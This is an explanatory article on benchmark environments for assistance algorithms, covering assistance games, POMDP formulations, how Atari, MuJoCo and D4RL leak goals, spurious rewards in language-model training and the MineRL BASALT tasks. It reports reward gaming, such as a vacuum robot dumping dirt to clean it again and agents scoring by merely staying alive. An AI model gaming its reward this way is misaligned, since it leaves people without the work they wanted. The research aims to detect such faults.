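# Benchmark environments for assistance algorithms: what makes a good testbed for learning human preferences

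## What an assistance algorithm does and what a test of it needs

An assistance algorithm is a method for producing an assistant, an AI system that helps a person whose goal it does not initially know. The assistant must work out the goal from what the person does, says or prefers, and it should be useful in the meantime. A robot that passes parts to someone building a shelf has this problem, as does a chatbot that receives a vague request and must either ask what the user meant or guess.

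Researchers compare assistance algorithms in testbeds. A testbed consists of an environment (usually simulated), its tasks, a human partner and a scoring rule. The partner is called "the human" even when it is a program standing in for a person. Many environments already exist for other kinds of machine learning, and whether one of them can be reused depends on what the assistance problem requires.

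### Rewards and feedback

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program acts in an environment, such as a game or a computer desktop. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes everything that matters for what happens next, such as where the players stand and which doors are open. The program picks an action and the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is the rule that picks the actions. A reward function gives each step a number for how well it serves the goal, and the return is the sum of those numbers over one run, or episode. Later rewards often count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step before it.

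Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given, so a person has to write it, and people do this badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, explained on the podcast TalkRL that a reward function specifies the best behaviour in every circumstance that could arise, and that no designer has checked them all.

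Learning from human feedback covers methods that do not use a handwritten reward function. In a demonstration, a person performs the task and the algorithm learns from the record. In a comparison, a person watches two clips of behaviour and picks the better one. In a correction, a person tells the system partway through a task what it should have done instead. People also reveal their preferences without meaning to. Shah's example is an unbroken vase on a table. Vases break easily and do not mend, so somebody presumably wants this one intact.

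Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that look for the reward function that would make observed behaviour sensible. *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective on LessWrong, describes a naive plan that people once based on it, which was to take a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, recover a reward function for human values, and train an AI to maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in the basic idea. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that watches someone make coffee could learn to seek coffee for itself. The second is more serious. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but someone who wants help will often stop to explain, or show where the spare beans are.

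### The assistance game

The alternative is to model both parties together. An assistance game is a two-player game in which the human and the assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows its parameters. These goal parameters, written θ, can encode anything that determines what the human wants. For a programming task, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AssistanceZero* that θ could be the set of tests the finished program has to pass.

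Formally, the game has a set of states, one set of actions for the human and another for the assistant, and a set Θ of possible goal parameters. Chance draws the first state and the goal parameters together from a distribution p(s, θ). The human sees θ and the assistant does not. At every step the human takes an action a_H and the assistant an action a_R (the R stands for "robot"), both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the environment moves on. The human's policy π_H can use θ. The assistant's policy π_R can use the whole history of states and actions so far, but never θ. A pair of policies earns the joint expected return

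J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ],

which is the average, over goals and chance events, of the discounted rewards that the two collect together.

The history in this definition contains no rewards. A designer may use the reward to train the assistant or to score it afterwards, but if the assistant could also see the reward during the episode, it could find rewarding actions by trial and error without needing to understand the human. Some variants do allow this. In the repeated game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human's preference may change every round, and the assistant learns each round's reward.

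The model builds on two earlier ones. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defined a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which an assistant watches someone pursue a goal from a known list and takes turns acting with them. It treated the human as part of the environment, with a fixed policy that could be a poor one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled the human as a player, who can teach the assistant.

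Their paperclip example shows the difference in numbers. A human makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human who acts as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. An assistant that started with no leaning either way and takes this choice at face value makes 90 more, worth 46.8. The human's best demonstration is instead to make one of each. That pair is worth 0.04 less, but it leads the assistant to conclude that the two items matter about equally and to make 50 of each, worth 50.

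By 2020 the name "assistance game" was in use for this model, and *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) had extended it to several humans with different wishes, who may have reason to mislead the assistant. The core definition has barely changed since, but the games have become much larger. Laidlaw and colleagues count fewer than twenty possible goals in earlier work and more than 10^400 in their own Minecraft building game.

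### Why the assistant's problem is partially observable

If the human's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a single-player problem, because it can treat the human as part of the environment. The full state of that environment is the pair (s, θ). The assistant observes s but not θ, which stays the same for the whole episode. Because part of the state is hidden, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Laidlaw and colleagues credit the proof of this equivalence to Shah and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*.

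Fern and colleagues describe assistance as a set of ordinary decision problems, one for each possible goal, all with the same states. Each episode places the assistant in one of these problems without telling it which. The human's actions are the only clues. The assistant keeps a probability for each goal, called its belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of θ by π_H(a_H | s, θ), the chance that a human with that goal would have taken the observed action, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The policy needs the history because the current state may not include all the evidence about the goal. For example, someone standing in a hallway may be heading for the kitchen or the front door, and their current position doesn't show whether they have already walked past the kitchen.

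The equivalence holds for one human policy at a time. If the human behaves differently, the assistant faces a different POMDP, which may have a different best policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a related result about the best pair of policies, the one that the human and assistant would choose if they could agree on everything beforehand. Finding that pair also reduces to solving a POMDP, and in the solution the human's actions may depend on what the assistant currently believes. Laidlaw and colleagues let their human respond only to the state and θ, which is simpler but leaves out people who notice that the assistant has misunderstood and change their behavior in response.

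Formulating assistance as a POMDP does not make it easy to solve. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even when the environment involves no chance. Their proof relies on a perverse case in which the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. A simple rule works well when the human is competent and accepts good help, and when wrong help does no harm. At each step, the assistant offers whatever would suit the largest share of the goals that are still possible. Each rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability, so with 64 equally likely goals the assistant makes at most six wrong offers.

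### Learning the goal first, or learning it while helping

In what Shah calls reward learning, one module estimates the reward function that captures what the human wants, and another acts to maximise the estimate. In assistance, a single policy does both jobs, and it can act to gather information about θ when that seems likely to be useful.

In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, wait for Alice, ask which filling she wants and then finish the pie. A system that must finish learning before it acts cannot follow this plan, because the robot asks its question after it has started baking. Such a system also has no good way to tell which questions matter. For example, where Alice would like to hide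 if Martians landed is a fact about her reward function, but only a system that considers what it is likely to do next can tell that asking about it would waste her time.

Reward learning is a special case of assistance. An assistance problem becomes a reward-learning problem when the game is split into two phases, with all the communication in the first and all the acting in the second. An environment with that split built in therefore cannot be used to measure what assistance adds to reward learning.

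Shah says the argument is limited to mathematically optimal agents and leaves aside how to build them. It also doesn't set assistance against learning from human feedback, since designers can use demonstrations, comparisons or corrections to train either sort of system. The standard game also assumes that the human knows θ, which people often don't. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a human who is still discovering what they like, and warned that methods that treat every choice as a settled preference can fail then.

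### A game with two goals

The smallest useful example has two goals, A and B, which are equally likely. The pair gets a reward of 10 if the assistant acts on the right goal and -10 if it acts on the wrong one. Before acting, the assistant may watch the human for one step, which reduces the reward by 1. The human's move indicates the true goal 90% of the time.

Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After watching, the assistant is right nine times out of ten, so watching first is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7. If the human makes the same move under both goals, the assistant learns nothing from watching. It is then right only half the time and still loses 1 for watching, so watching first is worth −1.

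Language-model assistants can run the same calculation. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that imagines the possible answers to a question, estimates how well it could act after each, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is better than acting now. On a household planning benchmark, it satisfied 56 to 59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a system trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

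That method plans only one question ahead, and so does the sum above. Suppose instead that the assistant could watch as often as it liked, with each observation giving an independent clue and subtracting 1 from the payoff. After one observation, acting immediately is worth 8, while observing once more and then acting is worth 7, so an assistant that plans one step ahead stops. The best plan is to keep watching until one goal is two clues ahead. From the start, that plan is worth about 7.3, compared with 7 for acting after one observation. The gain is small, and it exists only because the assistant can watch again when two clues disagree. Fern and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations of a door-opening game, where deeper search raised the share of the human's actions saved from 54% to 62% but increased the computing time per action from 0.03 seconds to 2.6.

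### The parts of a testbed

Changing one feature of the two-goal game at a time shows what a testbed must contain. These are the values of the two strategies in each version when only one look is allowed.

| Version of the game | Act at once | Watch, then act |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0 | 7 |
| The environment displays the goal | 10 | 9 |
| Goal A comes up 95% of the time | 9 | 8 |
| The human moves the same way under both goals | 0 | −1 |
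| Right and wrong actions earn 1 and −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| A wrong action costs nothing | 5 | 8 |

If the environment shows the goal, an assistant that never looks at the human gets the top score. The same happens when one goal is far more common than the others. If goal A comes up 95% of the time, even a move that points to goal B leaves A 68% likely, so watching the human never changes what the assistant does. A testbed therefore needs many plausible goals, none of them overwhelmingly likely, and an environment that doesn't reveal which one the human has.

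The human's behaviour also has to carry information, and whether it does depends partly on the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) analyses a game in which a person and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes. The first block is the same for both shapes, so the robot learns nothing from it. Later, the first shape can only continue with a block at the side, while the second can continue at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person is acting as if alone will treat a side block as weak evidence for the first shape. If the person wants that shape but the robot initially gave it a probability below one third, the robot will build the wrong shape whatever the person does. A robot that expects the person to be teaching interprets the side block correctly, since someone who wanted the second shape would have built upwards.

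So the choice of human partner is part of the test. In the two-goal game, an assistant that relies on the 90% figure will score −9 with a human whose habits are the opposite. A designer who simulates the human with the same model the assistant uses will never see that failure. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided this by simulating the user with a different model from the one they gave their assistant.

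The assistant also needs something worthwhile to do. If the stakes are 1 instead of 10, the look removes just as much uncertainty but is no longer worth taking. An algorithm that asks questions simply to become more certain would take it anyway. If only a final guess earns reward, the testbed measures how well the assistant recognises goals, but we learn little about how well it helps. Such a testbed lacks tasks like the pie crust, which is useful whatever the answer turns out to be. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' design criteria is that a testbed should offer many ways to help that need different amounts of knowledge about the goal.

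A test should penalize wrong actions at least some of the time. In the last row of the table, an assistant earns 5 without learning anything. In Fern and colleagues' door-opening game, a participant crosses a grid to fetch wood, food or gold. Each cell has four doors, and the assistant may open one before each move. Opening a wrong door is no worse than doing nothing, so the assistant never has a reason to hold back, and the game cannot test whether it would hold back when it should.

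A test also needs a score, which has to be calculated from the true θ even though the assistant never sees it. In a simulation this is easy, because the designer set θ. With real people, the experimenter has to arrange to know the goal, so Fern and colleagues had the computer choose it and show it to the participant. Scores should be averaged over many episodes, since an assistant that watches first in the two-goal game earns 9 in most episodes but −11 in about one in ten. The average also needs something to be compared with. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure the shortfall from the best possible pair of policies, which they call assistance regret. Fern and colleagues gave both an upper and a lower reference point. Their assistants cut the participants' actions by 51 and 55%, while an assistant that knew the goal from the start would have saved 78%, and one that opened doors at random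 would have saved 25%.

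## How ordinary reinforcement learning environments give the goal away

Most tests of learning from human feedback reuse environments that already have a reward function, usually Atari video games or robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. The researcher hides the reward from the algorithm, which learns from demonstrations or comparisons instead. These may come from people, but they often come from a program that can see the reward. At the end, the researcher measures how much of the hidden reward the trained agent collects. This is cheap and gives an exact score without human judges.

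The score should measure how well the algorithm learned what people wanted. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) argues that an environment designed to be hard for reinforcement learning may be a poor test of this, because the environment itself can contain information about the goal. An agent can then score well with bad feedback or none. Atari and MuJoCo reveal the goal much as one version of the two-goal game did, though less obviously.

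### Points for staying alive

The best-known case is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward as fast as it can. The episode ends early if the robot falls over. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) used Hopper to study generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method that trains two neural networks against each other. One network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a state and action come from an expert's demonstrations. The other network, the agent's policy, receives a reward of −log(1 − D) at each step, which is higher when its behaviour looks more like the expert's.

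Kostrikov and colleagues then froze the discriminator before it had learned anything. It output 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent received the same reward at every step, log 2 (about 0.69). The agent had no demonstrations to learn from, but it still collected around 1,000 points of Hopper's real reward, about a third of what the expert got. It also beat behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to copy recorded actions.

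In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps. An agent that earns the same amount at every step therefore learns not to fall, and Shah described the resulting policy in a 2021 newsletter as standing still. Hopper's real reward includes one point for each step the robot stays up, so standing still for a whole episode scores about 1,000. If a new method scores 1,000 on Hopper, the score alone doesn't show that it learned anything about hopping.

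Atari games have a similar problem. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without any reward from the game. Each agent had a network that predicted the result of its next action, and it earned reward when the prediction was wrong, so it sought out situations it could not yet predict. The curious agent collected more game points than one acting at random in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the network encoded the screen. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents came close to agents trained on the real score.

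In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The pattern of bricks becomes less familiar as more are knocked out, so an agent that seeks novelty earns points. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times.

Burda and colleagues removed the signal that an episode was over, because an agent can play Breakout well on a reward of +1 for every step it is alive. Their curious agents avoided dying even without that signal, so removing it does not make an Atari game a clean test. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at laying out games so that exploring leads the player through the task. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, however, the curious agent did worse than random play, so researchers have to measure the problem in each game.

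### What an ending is worth

Standard reinforcement learning code treats the reward after an episode ends as zero. This is harmless when the designer writes the reward by hand, because the zero is part of the task they defined, but it is an error when the reward is learned, since nothing in the feedback establishes that ending is worth zero.

Suppose an algorithm learns a reward from a human's comparisons between clips of equal length. Adding a constant, such as 5, to the reward of every step changes the total of every clip by the same amount, so the comparisons cannot determine the constant. But if episodes can end early, the constant can determine what the agent does. The agent gains by prolonging the episode if the reward for a typical step is positive, and by ending it as fast as it can if that reward is negative.

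In adversarial imitation, the reward's sign depends on its formula. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, and Kostrikov and colleagues use a three-state example to show that it can favor a detour over the expert's path. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step back earns nothing, because the expert never makes it. A fully trained discriminator gives the move from 1 to 2 a D of 1/2 and the move to the goal a D of 2/3, so these moves earn 0.69 and 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path has a total reward of 1.78 and the path with the detour has 2.44.

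A better discriminator would not help. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) considered a perfect one, which rewards the expert's actions and no others. The agent still gets more reward by alternating right and wrong actions forever than by finishing the task if the discount factor is above about 0.62, and in practice it is close to 1.

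Another common reward formula, log D, is never positive and produces the opposite fault, termination bias. Jena and colleagues tested it in small grid worlds. In two of them, an empty room and a room with a locked door and a key, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. With an untrained discriminator and no demonstrations, the agent still learned to complete the simpler tasks, because finishing was the only way to stop losing points. Another grid has four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In that grid, the agent settled on a poor policy even with a working discriminator and 1,000 demonstrations.

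A researcher who tries both formulas and keeps the one that works is therefore supplying part of the answer. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, saw this on a larger scale. In five of their ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to be better. On those tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the alternatives, but its advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected for the value of endings.

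Kostrikov and colleagues' correction is to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for being there. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible. The agent learned quickly with the correction, but without it could not learn the task at all, even from 600 human demonstrations. Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state makes all endings look alike, so the agent cannot tell the red door from the others. They prefer the reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned that early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, so most of these rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode early.

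A testbed designer can avoid this dispute by making all episodes the same length. Small diagnostic environments, such as the EarlyTerm tasks, test an algorithm for the fault directly.

### Goals in recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, with no new trial and error. This suits human feedback well, since people can compare recorded clips without a robot trying anything risky. But the recordings usually show an agent pursuing some goal, and many benchmarks later test the learner on that same goal.

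Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much this matters in D4RL, a standard collection of such datasets. They replaced the reward of every recorded step with zero, and in a second version with the average reward of the whole dataset. Then they trained offline algorithms on both versions and on the true rewards. One number summarises the comparison:

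U = (score with uninformative feedback − random score) / (score with true reward − random score),

where the random score is that of a policy that acts at random. This is the uninformative-feedback test. If U is near 0, an agent needs real information about the goal to do well. If U is near 1, an agent with empty feedback does as well as one that can see the true reward, and the environment cannot show whether anybody's feedback was any good.

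The dataset halfcheetah-medium records a two-legged simulated runner of middling skill. The policy trained on it scored 4096.0 with the true reward and 3984.4 with the average reward, while the random policy scored −285.8. So U = (3984.4 + 285.8) / (4096.0 + 285.8) = 4270.2 / 4381.8, or about 0.97. The table repeats this calculation for some other datasets, using whichever of the two empty rewards did better.

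| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 0.97 |
| hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 1.04 |
| hopper-random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 1.06 |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 0.80 |
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 0.13 |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | −0.11 |
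| flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | −0.73 |

The two mazes and flow-merge, a traffic task in which cars join a highway, pass easily. A negative U means that the agent did worse with the empty reward than it would have by acting at random. Shin and colleagues kept the mazes and flow-merge for their experiments, along with halfcheetah-random, which only just met their threshold of a 20% loss, and a robot kitchen task whose scores are rounded too coarsely to be very informative. They attribute the difference to the data. The maze recordings show a ball travelling between randomly chosen points, so copying them does not take the ball to the target used in the test.

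The result can depend on which empty signal the researcher uses. On hopper-random, the zero reward gives a U of only 0.10, so the dataset would pass a test that used zeros alone, but the average reward gives 1.06. This is probably because the average is a positive constant and Hopper's episodes can end early, so an agent collects more reward by surviving longer.

U also depends on the algorithm. The scores above come from advantage-weighted regression (AWR). With the true reward, AWR got 4096.0 on halfcheetah-medium but only 467.8 on halfcheetah-expert, even though the recordings there are much better. Empty rewards matched the true reward on halfcheetah-expert too, but this is little evidence about the environment because the policy they matched was so bad. A fair comparison uses the strongest algorithm available.

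Without the test, a reader could misjudge the results of Shin and colleagues' own method, which learns a reward from simulated comparisons between recorded clips. On a scale where the random policy gets 0 and the true reward 100, the method scored 103 on halfcheetah-medium, but a constant reward gets 97 there, so the comparisons added little. On maze2d-umaze the method scored 93.5 and a constant reward gets only 13, so most of that score came from the comparisons.

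Shin and colleagues proved that AWR turns into behaviour cloning when every reward is zero. This explains why empty rewards work on datasets from experts, since copying good recordings produces good behaviour, but not why some policies do better than the recordings they learned from. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found such policies repeatedly in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using rewards that were zero, random or the exact negative of the true reward. On some Hopper datasets, agents trained on these wrong rewards beat agents trained on the true one.

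Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism. An offline algorithm cannot try an action to see what happens, so it assumes the worst about actions that the data do not cover. The resulting policy stays within situations covered by the data for as long as it can. In Hopper, the recordings stop when the robot falls, so staying within the data means keeping the robot upright. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that contains lava and a key, which is the goal. Recordings that touch the lava end early. A pessimistic agent reaches the key under all three wrong rewards, while behaviour cloning fails because it copies one step at a time without considering where recordings end. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will learn a near-optimal policy from wrong rewards if the data are biased in this way.

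The effect weakens where the theory predicts it should. Some Hopper datasets mix recordings from many policies, which leaves several ways of staying inside the data, and agents trained there on wrong rewards usually did worse than agents trained on the true one. All halfcheetah recordings last exactly 1,000 steps, so length carries no information about the goal, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour in the data. Li and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating an offline algorithm also train it on wrong rewards.

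A stronger remedy is to use the same data for several goals. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a pole hinged to it, then used them to teach three behaviours: balancing the pole, spinning it clockwise and spinning it counter-clockwise. An algorithm that ignores the feedback produces the same policy all three times, and that policy can't do all three. With feedback, the pole stayed balanced for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings, and spun counter-clockwise for 190 steps, compared with 72.

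### Tuning on the hidden reward

Even in a good environment, researchers can leak the goal when they tune an algorithm. They usually choose settings, such as network size and learning rate, by running several versions and keeping the one that scores highest on the hidden reward. Shah warned that this probably makes algorithms that learn from human feedback look better than they are.

Orsini and colleagues show how many such choices there are. They varied more than 50 settings of adversarial imitation, trained over 500,000 agents, and scored each one by the environment's own reward. For each setting they reported the 95th percentile of performance, which is roughly what a researcher can expect after trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. This is a sensible way to find out which settings matter, but someone who builds an assistant for a real person has no hidden reward to consult,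 so they can't tell which of the 13 is best. It would be more honest to choose the settings on one group of goals, freeze them, and report the score on goals not used for tuning.

### Demonstrations from programs and from people

Synthetic demonstrations usually come from a reinforcement learning agent trained on the hidden reward. Orsini and colleagues compared such demonstrations with human ones in two tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. The source of the demonstrations changed which algorithm was better. The best reward was log D − log(1 − D) with synthetic demonstrations and −log(1 − D) with human ones, where D is the discriminator's output. Giving the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the states usually helped with synthetic data and hurt with human data.

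People also behave differently from trained agents; for instance, they stop to think. In the state where someone pauses, the recording mostly shows them doing nothing and shows the useful action only once, at the end, so an imitator may learn to wait there. Orsini and colleagues suspect that −log(1 − D) works better with human demonstrations because the penalty it implies is bounded. The other formula can penalise an agent without limit for entering a state that the demonstrator never entered, which is harsh when the agent cannot reproduce a person's timing.

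These results cover only two tasks, and the human recordings differed in other ways too. The people could stop whenever they thought they had finished, while the agent always had to run for 200 steps, and some of the hammering demonstrations look like failures. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the data were collected. Still, a testbed with only synthetic demonstrations would have made the wrong method look best here, and testing an assistant with a simulated human partner carries the same risk.

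### Random rewards for language models

The same problem turned up in language models. Developers often train these models on mathematics problems, using an automatic check that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the check with a coin flip, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model gained 29.1 points with correct rewards, and 24.1 when only answers that matched a wrong label were rewarded. If the untrained model takes the place of the random policy, U for the coin flip is 21.4 / 29.1, or about 0.74.

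The same rewards usually did nothing for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. They also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. There, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solution as a Python program, although it can't run one. It got 60.9% of problems right when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. In a 2026 revision they traced the increase to clipping, a part of the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of an answer. Random rewards favour no answer on average, but clipping biases the updates towards whatever the model already tends to do.

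Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It completed no problems this way on a benchmark released after the model. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They also found that much of Qwen's apparent gain on MATH-500 came from a low starting score, because the prompt format used at the start of training suppressed the base model's performance. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu likewise argue that several reported gains, including those in *Spurious Rewards*, look large because the baselines were too low.

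Contamination can't be the whole explanation, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on synthetic problems that no model could have memorised. They took two versions of the model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, when it had begun training on more specialised material. They trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With another set, they gained 2.9 and 13.7. Since the training signal was identical, the difference must come from the model. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has but does not reliably use.

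The most striking result from coin flips is a run that rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. It was the best of 16 runs, and identifying it required seeing the true scores, so the result depends partly on the hidden reward. The averages better show the effect of coin flips alone.

The mechanism is still disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. Which explanation is right matters less for designing a test. What the model learned before the experiment favours good behaviour regardless of the feedback, as falling over does in Hopper. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several families of models and including a run with spurious rewards as a control, which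 amounts to the uninformative-feedback test.

### Whether recorded games are good enough

Some researchers think existing games are adequate testbeds, provided the demonstrations come from people. Datasets such as Atari-HEAD and CrowdPlay contain recordings of people playing Atari games. If the players are beginners who try to win but play badly, an algorithm that merely copies them will also play badly, so one that plays well has presumably inferred what they were trying to do. The game keeps an exact score, and anyone can repeat the experiment. Human judges can't score as exactly, and Shah and colleagues concede that evaluation by people is never perfectly replicable.

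This is a fair point about synthetic demonstrations, but human recordings do not fix the other faults. An agent can beat a beginner at Breakout by staying alive, without learning anything about the beginner. Pong offers even less to infer because, as Shah says, you either hit the ball back or you die. The argument holds only for games where an agent with empty feedback does badly, so researchers have to test such an agent first.

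Changing the goals would help more. A reader of Shah's newsletter suggested versions of Pong in which both players try to lose, and of Breakout in which the player must leave bricks of certain colours standing and can miss the ball without dying. A constant reward would be little use in either. But a dataset of recorded play can test only reward learning, not assistance, because the recorded player can't answer a question, wait for help or change course when the assistant gets something wrong. Shah and colleagues instead set their BASALT competition in Minecraft, where people pursue many different goals in the same world.

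## Open worlds with goals that are hard to write down

BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, consists of four tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players roam a landscape made of blocks and can dig up and rebuild most of it. Shah and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and it ran as a contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, that year and the next. None of the tasks has a reward function. Entrants get a short description in English, recordings of people doing the task, and a version of the game that a program can play. Afterwards, people watch videos of two agents attempting the same task and say which did better.

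### Why people do the scoring

Shah gave two criteria for a realistic task. Its reward function should be hard to write, and an agent should be able to pursue many other goals in the same world.

The second criterion addresses the problem with Hopper and Breakout. A Minecraft player who starts in a village might farm, trade, mine or burn the village down, and nothing in the game favours building a pen for two sheep. An agent that only tries to stay alive will end the waterfall task without having made a waterfall. This argument is plausible, but neither contest's leaderboard includes an agent trained on empty feedback, which would have tested it directly.

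The first criterion seems to rule out automatic scoring. If a program could rate the waterfall in each attempt, entrants could use its output as the reward during training, so the task would have a reward function. If the reward is hard to write, the scoring program must be equally hard to write, and people have to judge the attempts.

This argument has a gap, because the organisers can use information that the agent can't see. Minecraft keeps an exact record of every block, so a scoring program could use it to check a fence for holes, while the agent sees only the screen. When a reader suggested scoring parts of the tasks automatically, Shah acknowledged that the organisers could have designed tasks this way, but said they had not thought of any they liked as much.

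Other Minecraft benchmarks use automatic checks. *MineExplorer* (2026) scores agents with rule-based milestones and compares the results with human ratings on a five-point scale. Attempts that passed every milestone had an average rating close to 4, while those that failed every milestone averaged less than 3. So rules can separate clear successes from clear failures, at least in tasks built around milestones, but this result doesn't show whether they could judge how attractive a waterfall is.

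Human judging is slow, and the organisers expected it to cost about $100 per entry, but it avoids two of the faults of ordinary environments. Researchers have no hidden reward to tune their settings on. They also have to record demonstrations from real people, because writing a program that does the tasks well enough would take a lot of work.

### The four tasks

The descriptions below follow the documentation of MineRL, the toolkit that lets programs play Minecraft.

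| Task | Starting point | Goal | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | A grassy plain, with no items | Find a cave without digging down to it, and end the episode inside | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Mountains, with a bucket of water and a few tools | Make a beautiful waterfall, then end the episode at a spot with a nice view of it | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | A village, with fences, gates and animal food | Build a pen beside a house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
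| BuildVillageHouse | A village, with materials for many styles of building | Build a house in the village's style and in a suitable place, without harming the village, then turn slowly to show it | 12 minutes |

Minecraft has no camera, so in the waterfall task the final image on the screen counts as the agent's photograph. In 2021, the agent took the picture by throwing a snowball.

Phrases like "beautiful" and "in the style of the village" make these rewards hard to write. The organisers told entrants that they preferred slight deviations from the existing houses to exact copies, so even a block-by-block comparison with a real village house would be a poor way to score a build. FindCave fits the first criterion least well, because an agent is either in a cave or not, and the hard part is recognising a cave from the picture.

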